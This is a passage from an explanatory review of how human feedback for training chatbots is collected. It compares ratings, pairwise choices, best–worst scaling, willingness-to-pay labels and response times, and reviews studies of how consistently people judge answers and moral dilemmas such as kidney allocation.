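Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was compared with the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference had almost no effect on their choices (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not how they priced the bets. Reversals were also less common than with selling prices, which tend to be higher.

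Another explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. One student said that his assessment of the long shot changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". The same could easily happen with chatbot answers. A patient who reads an answer listing four side effects of a drug may not notice that any are missing until they see another answer that lists seven.

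Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the answer format causes the trouble, a developer should think carefully about the scale. If the trouble comes from showing people each item on its own, a better scale won't help much, and the developer should give them something to compare it with.

### Ratings and choices for chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of ratings and choices for training language models. The study used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen online workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment. Four workers judged each item, and the main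 analysis combined three of those judgments.

The researchers then converted the ratings into choices. If one answer scored 5 and the other 4, the first answer won, and equal scores made a tie. When they combined ratings to measure agreement among workers, they rounded the average to a whole number. The high share of ties suggests that they also rounded averages for this conversion. Rounding can turn a difference of two-thirds of a point into a tie, because averages of 5.33 and 4.67 both become 5.

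By this measure, ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs. That sounds as if people usually preferred one answer when rating and the other when choosing, but most of the disagreements involved ties:

| Result for the 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same result, including ties | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

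When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, which is still not very good, since coin flips would agree half the time. If the two methods were unrelated but each kept its overall share of ties and winners, they would agree on 33% of all pairs, so the actual agreement of 40.6% is only modestly higher.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from the method, because different people did the rating and the choosing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one worker's choice matched the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between ratings and choices under the same scoring, so the two methods agreed about as well as people using the same method did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because three people's combined judgment should be steadier than one person's.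 A better baseline would compare the choices of two separate groups, with three people from each group judging each pair of answers. Without that baseline, the 60% figure doesn't show how much the form of the question changed people's judgments.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, both rate and compare a much larger set of answers, so differences between judges can't explain the disagreements. The model's ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Most of the disagreements again involved ties, and the two methods gave opposite winners in only 9% of pairs. GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed on 50% of a small sample. Both models are now old, and a model's inconsistency isn't direct evidence about people.

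In a further test, the judges saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, the winner differed from the one based on separate ratings. The judges gave scores under both methods, so this result suggests that seeing the answers side by side matters. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also measured how often repeating the separate ratings produced the same winners.

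### Accuracy and density

According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between two. The abstract makes this claim about only one comparison, and an example in the full paper shows nearly the reverse. The task there was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, in 15 to 30 words, that mentioned PersonX and PersonY once each. Neither answer contained a blank. The first was short, and the second was a rambling story about the two people arguing over an orange.

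The raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. One rater wrote that everything was wrong with the second answer. But two of the three people who compared the answers chose the second. One said that the second answer managed "to make a riddle out of it" and that the first was boring in comparison.

The comments suggest a plausible reason. People who saw only one answer checked it against the instructions, and the second answer broke more of them. People who saw both noticed that neither had done the task, so they looked for another difference. One pair of answers and nine people are too few to establish whether raters generally favor dense answers. Across the whole data set, neither ratings nor choices favored longer answers.

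Pairs on which rating and ranking agreed on a winner generally had larger differences in ratings than pairs on which they disagreed. For example, in one pair of answers to a question about Manchester United's leading goal scorer, the first named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, and the second named a "Sir. Ralph Chapman", with 414. All three people who compared the answers chose the first, and the raters gave it a 7 and the second a 1.

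### Which model wins

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of method affects the finished model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new questions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked its favorite. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either ratings or choices. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

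| How people judged the answers | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating each one | 5.0 | 4.3 |

When people evaluated the models by choosing between answers, the model trained on choices did about twice as well as the model trained on ratings. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on ratings was ahead by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of about four points either way for a win rate from 553 questions. The same thing happened when GPT-3.5 did the judging. It also happened when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training, so the different training formulas don't seem to be responsible.

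A company that uses choices for both training and evaluation may therefore overestimate how much its model has improved. The model has learned to produce whatever people notice when two answers are side by side, and the evaluation rewards the same things. People using a chatbot usually see one answer at a time, which is closer to what the raters saw.

### Naming the best and the worst

People can also judge more than two answers at once. A full ranking of four answers shows which answer is preferred in each of the six pairs, but people must order the middle two, which are often the hardest to tell apart. Best–worst scaling avoids this by asking people to name only the best and the worst.

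Suppose a rater names A the best of four answers and D the worst. Then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Naming the best and worst of n items settles 2n − 3 pairs. For nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, this would settle only 15 of 36 pairs, so the method works best with small sets.

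To turn these judgments into scores, researchers place each item in several sets. They subtract the number of times people called it the worst from the number of times people called it the best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. An item that appeared eight times and was called the best four times and the worst once scores (4 − 1)/8, or 0.375. Scores range from −1 to 1 and depend on the other items in the sets, so a mediocre answer can score well if the others are worse.

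Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). People judged how positive or negative English words and short phrases were. The researchers split each method's judgments in half, calculated scores from each half and checked how closely the two sets matched. With the same total number of judgments, best–worst scaling was more reliable.

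The advantage may not carry over to long chatbot answers, though. People can take in four words at a glance and are judging a single quality. With four long answers, they would have to remember the first while reading the last, and might be weighing accuracy against tone.

### Coarser scales

The number of points on a rating scale also affects how much it records. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. They gave separate ratings for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness and sensitivity. The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and used another language model to score how toxic the trained models' answers were.

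Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a two-point version. The reduction with the five-point scale was about 22% larger than with the two-point scale.

However, everyone had used the same five-point scale. The researchers made the shorter scales afterward by merging answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" and, for the two-point version, dropping neutral ratings. The experiment therefore shows that discarding detail makes the data less useful for training, but not whether people would have judged differently if given only two options. Some of the two-point scale's disadvantage may also come from having fewer ratings.

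How researchers combined the ratings mattered more than the number of points. Keeping every person's rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.229, and taking the majority rating lowered it by only 0.158. When one person in three found an answer very toxic, the average still reflected that rating, but the majority vote discarded it.

### Reading and listening

People's judgments can depend on whether they read or hear the answers, even when the question and scale are the same. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had some people read pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts and others hear a computer voice read them aloud. Both groups rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie. About nine people in each group rated each answer.

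Going by average ratings, readers and listeners agreed on the winner for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. They agreed more often when the difference between the answers was large. Noise probably explains part of the disagreement, because many pairs were close. But the effect of listening varied across prompts by more than chance could explain under the researchers' statistical model. When giving their reasons, readers more often wrote about detail, while listeners more often mentioned the user and whether the answer would help. Broukhim and colleagues think listening may encourage people to judge the answer as a whole instead of analyzing its content.

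Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but more so among readers, who can see at a glance that an answer is long. When listeners picked one answer as better, the median gap between their two ratings was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who counted only gaps of more than 25 points as preferences would therefore keep the typical reader's choice but record the typical listener's as a tie. Of three other voices tested, only the most expressive moved listeners' gaps toward readers'. The neutral voice in the main experiment may therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

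The study also measured how many raters a developer needs. Reliability here means roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. For one reader it was only 0.24. If one person's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k people is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging the ratings of nine readers raises reliability from 0.24 to 9 × 0.24 / (1 + 8 × 0.24), or about 0.74. For nine listeners, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.31 to about 0.80. An average of nine ratings of a chatbot answer is therefore fairly dependable, although a single rating is mostly noise.

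### When comparison is more reliable

The usual argument for comparisons is that people make them more consistently than ratings. The argument is most convincing when people use a scale differently but agree about the order. If one person rates two answers 6 and 5 and a stricter person rates them 3 and 2, both still prefer the first answer. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the men saw less toxicity or used the scale more leniently. A comparison removes the effect of leniency, but it also removes any real difference in how toxic the two groups found the answers overall.

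Comparison also helps when items differ in one quality that has no obvious unit, as with Thurstone's handwriting samples or the positive and negative words. The case for comparison is weaker with chatbot answers, which differ in many ways at once. Bansal and colleagues found that a worker's rating differed from the average of three others by about one point out of seven, and that choices matched 62.7% of the time. These figures are in different units, so they don't show which method was more reliable. Ali and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), people were about equally reliable with five-point ratings and pairwise choices, and reward models learned more from the ratings.

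Comparisons also have errors. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, people favored whichever answer came second. Researchers can balance the order across people and correct a set of ratings for the remaining effect, but they can't tell from a single choice whether the order decided it. A method can also give consistent results that are wrong. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study priced the long shots higher much more consistently than they chose either kind of bet, probably because they kept starting from the same large prize when they set a price.

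A rating records how good a person judges an answer to be by itself. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, a comparison still produces a winner, and the reward model learns to prefer it. Two ratings of 1 would show that neither answer is acceptable. Ratings also let a developer compare answers to different questions and find out which subjects a chatbot handles badly. Pairwise choices usually can't do this, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer could add 5 to the score of every answer about drugs, and nothing to the answers about cooking, without changing the predicted choice in any of these pairs.

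Separate ratings can also record that an answer is good in one way and bad in another. Of the answers that participants in Ali and colleagues' study rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. A developer could get some of this information from comparisons by asking about each quality separately, but would learn only which answer was less toxic, not whether either one was toxic.

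## Asking how much an improvement is worth

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. The strength may not matter for a single question, since the developer wants the better answer either way. It matters when the developer chooses between two models, because each model usually answers some questions better than the other.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts:

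| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

Model A is better overall, by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6, but a developer who counts wins would choose Model B because it wins two of the three comparisons. The numbers are invented and extreme, but Model A would still be the right choice if the medical correction were worth only 0.5.

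Training constantly involves trade-offs like this. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimization. The model improved on average but got worse on 27% of the examples. The choices used to train it contained no information about which examples mattered least.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from choices alone. Let ≿ be the developer's preference over whole models, F the set of models the developer could feasibly train, and D a data set that records which of two answers is better for each of N prompts. An algorithm f takes D and F and returns a model. The theorem is that no f can guarantee

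f(D, F) ≿ π for every model π in F

for all possible sets F and preferences ≿, however large N is.

To prove this, suppose there are only two feasible models, one better at medical questions and the other better at polishing emails. One developer runs a health service and another sells a writing tool. They agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so their data sets are identical. The algorithm therefore has to give both developers the same model, which will be wrong for one of them.

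Statisticians call this an identification problem. Even a million error-free comparisons would fit either developer's preference equally well, so collecting more of them can't help.

The preference in the theorem belongs to the developer. Whitfill and Slocum deliberately leave out the problem of combining conflicting preferences, so the result holds even if all the annotators agree. Asking people directly which model they prefer is also difficult. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two chatbots such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

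The theorem shows that an algorithm can go wrong, but not how often or how badly. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how bad the result can be. In its mathematical model, training chooses among strategies that a language model already has. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the resulting model can be worse than the best possible one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

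Their result holds even without rare disasters. Suppose a direct strategy scores 1 on two questions and 0 on a third, while a careful strategy scores 0.9 on all three. The careful strategy has the higher total, 2.7 to 2, but loses two of the three comparisons. Zhao and colleagues think this is why preference training discourages models from backtracking in their reasoning. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator and choose between two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning problems. It usually preferred the answer without backtracking, although human annotators might choose differently.

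Research from 2026 qualifies the theorem without overturning it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that comparisons can't identify the best answer exactly, but it describes methods that limit the loss. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show that one comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average value to a population. They assume that an answer's value to a person is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that each person's weights are the same for every prompt.

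This assumption makes comparisons on one prompt informative about others. If people will give up a lot of polish for a little safety in one answer, a developer can apply the same exchange rate elsewhere. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof can weigh prompts however they like, so there is no exchange rate to carry over. Ge and colleagues also need a suitable pair of answers for every possible trade-off between features, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

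### Why win rates don't measure importance

The Bradley–Terry model turns win rates into score differences. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these differences don't measure how much an improvement is worth, because correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous health advice will both win nearly every comparison and so get about the same score.

Most data sets also have too few judgments of each pair to estimate a win rate. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many comparisons by the same person would reveal how strong that person's preferences are if the Bradley–Terry model were correct, but that it isn't obvious whether comparisons from people with different preferences would do the same. Zhao and colleagues add that a developer would have to know in advance exactly how inconsistency relates to strength. The relation that Bradley–Terry assumes is clearly wrong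 for spelling mistakes, because it predicts that a trivial correction would win only slightly more than half the time, when people would choose it much more often.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. Unlike points on a rating scale, amounts of money have a known size, so $5 is five times as much as $1.

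They also changed what the reward model learns. Instead of predicting which answer wins, it predicts the payment w for replacing answer y with answer y′ on prompt x. Training minimizes the sum of squared errors:

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

If a labeler would pay 5 and the two scores differ by 3, the error is (3 − 5)², or 4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the payments are accurate for every pair of answers, the model with the highest average score is always the one the developer prefers.

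The scores are still relative, but the payments, unlike the choices, show how a difference between two answers about drugs compares with a difference between two answers about cooking.

The resulting data set, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments of answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The five labelers were undergraduates and freelancers paid about $15 an hour. They reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. Only one labeler judged each pair used for training, and on a small separate set the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

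The published examples look sensible. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a proper answer about data structures. Another pair got a value of 0.13. Both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal.

### Tests of the payments

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict held-out payments. The model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error. This shows that the payments follow a learnable pattern that the choices don't fully reveal.

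The result is better evidence of consistency than of validity. It doesn't show that the payments reflect importance, because the test only checks predictions against stated payments. If the labelers habitually offered more for longer answers, a model could learn that habit and predict the held-back payments just as well.

Another experiment comes closer to testing validity. Labelers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices.

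The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Whitfill and Slocum counted both methods as correct when a labeler was indifferent between the models, and their percentages imply that this happened in 12 of the 48. In the other 36, the payments were right 32 times and the choices 4 times. This is the strongest evidence for the payment method, because the theorem is about preferences between whole models. However, labelers may simply have added up their own three payments. The researchers also picked this version of the experiment after piloting several and seeing promising results, which may have inflated the advantage.

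They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on the real data:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with labelers' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
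| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As Whitfill and Slocum predicted, training on payments helped with substance and hurt with style. But neither model learned the labelers' choices well, since random guessing would match them half the time. The gain on Arena-Hard is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points, and the researchers report no margins of error for these results. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

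The scores also depended heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Across three values, the model trained on payments had payment-weighted scores ranging from 28.2% to 75.6%, though it beat the model trained on choices each time.

In a simulation where a reward model calculated exact strengths, the advantage was much larger. The model trained on strengths received 50% more reward on average. Information about strength therefore seems valuable if people can supply it accurately.

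### Objections to stated payments

The most obvious objection is that nobody paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum respond that real and hypothetical payments are usually fairly similar, citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. Uniform exaggeration would also be harmless, since doubling every payment leaves the best model unchanged. It would be a problem if labelers exaggerated more for some improvements than others, for instance by naming a high price for safety because it sounds responsible.

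It is also unclear whose benefit the labelers were pricing. A labeler who doesn't have emphysema gains nothing from a better answer about it, and has to imagine being the patient, caring about the patient, or running the company. The labelers were asked how much they would be happy to spend, while the theorem is about what the developer wants.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, avoided some of this problem by asking people about models they had used themselves. They invited back 530 participants from the PRISM project, who talked with four models and then rated them, ranked them and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. These payments were also hypothetical. The payments and ratings put the models in the same order, and a participant's highest payment and highest rating went to the same model 72.3% of the time. Average differences in payment were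 also roughly proportional to differences in rating. Participants rated the best-liked model 5.8 points out of 100 above an ordinary model and would pay 43 cents more for it, while they rated the least-liked model 3.6 points below an ordinary one and would pay 22 cents less.

This agreement is reassuring, but it also suggests that the payments added little information to the ratings. Participants gave both in the same session, so they may have based one on the other. People who never asked a medical question had no reason to pay more for a model that answers such questions safely.

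Another objection is that a dollar matters less to a rich labeler than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the payments vary. But if one labeler happened to see more medical errors than the others, the correction would shrink that labeler's payments even though the errors were more serious.

The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), which studies how much people would have to receive to switch to the option they rejected, notes that when this assumption fails, comparisons of small amounts are the most likely to be wrong. Some CardinalPrefs labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money, and the data set combines both kinds of label.

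The most serious objection to the method is that the amounts people say they would pay often vary little with the size of the benefit. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. If labelers treat chatbot errors the same way, they might offer $2 to fix a typo and $20 to fix a fatal dosing error. A model that fixed eleven typos would then score $22, more than a model that fixed the dosing error.

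In CardinalPrefs, very large payments were rarer than a logistic curve like Bradley–Terry's would predict. Whitfill and Slocum consider this evidence against Bradley–Terry, but that curve describes how judgments of one pair vary, and the payments came from thousands of different pairs. Very large payments may be rare because few chatbot answers are dangerous, or because labelers understate large benefits. Researchers could test these explanations by inserting pairs with errors of known severity.

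Two points partly answer this objection. The labelers saw many improvements of different sizes, while each of Desvousges and colleagues' groups saw only one, and people may find it easier to judge size when they can compare. Even a price that is much too low for the fatal dose still gives it more weight than a typo, while counting wins gives them equal weight.

### Cheaper signals of strength

Annotators for many data sets already say whether one answer is slightly or much better than another. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined such labels in HelpSteer3, where annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. The results support using one annotator's strength labels to help predict whether another will agree, but they don't establish that the steps between ratings are equal. So developers can't assume that one preference of strength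 3 outweighs two of strength 1.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz et al., 2025) compared several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a data set in which four people judged each pair of responses. It used each signal only to rank preferences by strength, then trained reward models to reproduce that ranking. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the score on a reward model benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response time didn't help.

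Agreement did best, but it is a win rate based on only four people. If two answers differ only by a typo, all four will prefer the one without it, so agreement can make a reward model more accurate without showing which improvements are important.

Response time is attractive because it takes almost no effort to record. The usual theory is that people gather evidence until it favors one option strongly enough, which happens sooner when the difference between the options is large. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard version of this theory, the drift-diffusion model. The evidence starts at zero and drifts toward the better answer at a speed equal to the reward difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches +½ or −½.

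Under this model, an answer with a reward advantage of 4.6 wins 99% of the time, and one with an advantage of 9.2 wins 99.99% of the time. The win rates are almost the same, but the average decision takes about half as long with the larger advantage. Response times could therefore distinguish strengths of preference that choices alone can't.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that adding response times significantly improved learning from choices between images. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows mathematically that response times can reveal a population's average preference even when the labelers are anonymous and disagree. It also urges developers to record response times, which standard data sets for language models don't yet include.

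Response time is harder to interpret for text than for images because long answers take longer to read, whatever the reader thinks of them. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response time failed on MultiPref because annotators also had to explain and categorize their choices. A simpler task might give better results, but response time would still measure how easy a choice is. A reader can spot a typo in a second but may need several minutes to check a dose, so treating faster choices as stronger preferences would make the typo seem more important than the dose.

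Developers may not need to measure the strength of every preference. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that a small number of cardinal judgments, added to ordinary comparisons, can keep the loss within a fixed limit however many strategies the model has. They suggest having people flag especially bad answers. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the developer could learn from a single flag on Model B's medical answer that two wins on style don't make it the better model.

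## The same person asked the same question again

When two ways of asking favor different answers, the method may not be the only cause, because people might also contradict themselves if they rated the same answers again a week later. To find out, researchers have to ask the same person exactly the same question again, but most AI developers ask each person each question only once.

Survey researchers and psychologists have repeated questions for decades, and they have found several reasons why a single answer can mislead.

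### Missing, constructed and misread preferences

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, a person's earlier answer barely predicted the later one, which suggests that many people had no opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results a lot.

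A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who ran the experiments on bets with Sarah Lichtenstein, argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people work out an answer from whatever seems relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. The question influences what seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference still contains some information about the person, because it draws on things the person cares about, although a differently worded question might have drawn on other things.

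Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. A question about which answer is more "helpful" lacks this property when some annotators read the word as informative and others as supportive. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do with the body. An annotator with the first reading prefers an answer that lists the options and their costs, and one with the second prefers an answer that starts with condolences. The developer might conclude that the two have different values and need different chatbots, when they only understood the question differently.

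Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply these ideas to RLHF, propose several tests of consistency:

| Test | What a changed answer may indicate |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question later | No opinion, carelessness or a change of mind |
| Reword the question but keep its meaning | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Reverse the order of two answers | A choice based on position |
| Ask about other cases that involve the same value | No settled position on that value |

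None of these tests can detect a failure of measurement invariance, because people can misread a word the same way every time. To detect one, researchers can ask people how they understood the word, or look for statistical signs that a question works differently in different groups.

An exact repeat can also miss a constructed preference, because the same wording on the same screen may lead a person to construct it again. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students priced the safe bet at 400 points every time, even though his prices contradicted his choices. When answers do change, the repeat alone doesn't show why.

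### Two patients and one kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize.

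This is one of the repeated pairs from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterward | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

People chose Patient A 63% of the time. Two other repeated pairs were similarly controversial, while nearly everyone agreed on the remaining three.

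The researchers defined stability as the share of times a person made their more common choice between the same two patients. They analyzed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, average stability was about 99% for the uncontroversial pairs and 86–88% for the controversial ones.

Stability can't fall below 50%, which makes these numbers look a little better than they are. Someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would have a stability of about 59% on average. Someone with a stability of 86% would give the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time. Stability also varied a lot between people. On the pair above, 20 people always chose the same patient, and four had a stability below 60%. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

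Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of this. The researchers excluded every session in which a person failed an attention check. In the second study, people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair above, they averaged 11.4 seconds for an unusual choice and 10.0 for a usual one. On the other two controversial pairs, they averaged 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 and 12.4 versus 9.1.

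The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability either. One of the uncontroversial pairs also differed on all five features, and people were 99% stable on it.

Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature, then used the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This result is partly circular, because the repeated choices helped determine the weights. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model will give those patients similar scores.

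*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analyzed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. It avoided the circularity by estimating the weights only from pairs that didn't repeat. Choices were again less stable when the patients' scores were close. On average, people changed their answers about 6–20% of the time.

Thurstone would have expected this, because his method depends on people being inconsistent about close calls. But a developer who asks each person only once can't measure their inconsistency, because a single choice of Patient A could come from someone who would choose A every time or only 55% of the time.

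Questions that involve close calls are also the most informative. A choice between two nearly equal patients helps show how many years of life a person would trade for a fairer place in the queue, while an easy choice shows very little. Boerstler and colleagues point out that developers therefore depend most on the least stable answers.

Some people may have been indifferent between the two patients. The survey had no option for a tie, so someone who consistently saw the patients as equal could still have chosen differently each time. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients themselves would not be indifferent, so a system that helps allocate kidneys needs to recognize when the people it learned from had no preference.

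### Changed answers and changed minds

People can change their answers without changing how they make decisions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish response noise from preference noise. With response noise, people always weigh the features the same way but waver when two patients come out nearly equal. With preference noise, the weights themselves vary, so a person might care most about dependents on Monday and about waiting time on Thursday.

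The difference matters to developers who save time by basing each question on a person's earlier answers. In simulations with response noise, the better of two such methods learned people's preferences faster than random questions did. With preference noise, it was faster only when the noise was small.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in how people made their decisions. They trained a statistical model on each session's choices, then used every model to predict a choice for each of 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models from different sessions with the same person made the same prediction 79.6% of the time on average. Models of different people did so 73.4% of the time, so by this measure people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other.

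For comparison, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always chose the patient who had waited longer, then broke ties by dependents, years of life gained and so on. Models trained on these simulated sessions agreed 88.6% of the time. They take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that real people changed their decision-making between sessions.

However, the simulated people never wavered. A real person with fixed weights who wavers on close calls would also produce models that agree less than 88.6% of the time, so the gap could be response noise. The follow-up has better evidence of real change, because its models agreed less when more time passed between sessions, which wavering alone wouldn't cause. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12, but the study lasted only about two weeks.

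Keswani and colleagues also found that people changed in different ways. Those with the most stable choices relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others used many features throughout and kept changing how much each one counted. The first group may have been working out what they thought, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have been getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices look the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them which answers to prefer.

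The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse with time after training. The researchers conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. Learning those reasons is one purpose of interviews about kidney decisions.

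These results come from online participants with no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might be more stable, or unstable for other reasons.

### Similar questions in PRISM and PluriHarms

The kidney studies repeated questions on purpose, but Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing data for cases in which one person had scored two very similar items. They used PRISM, whose paired answers differed mostly in tone, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. Both data sets use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers counted scores that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

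| Data set | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Some of the inconsistencies were extreme. One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a chatbot and gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" In PluriHarms, one person gave two similar prompts about a nuclear reactor harm ratings of 100 and 0. The first asked how to override the reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns.

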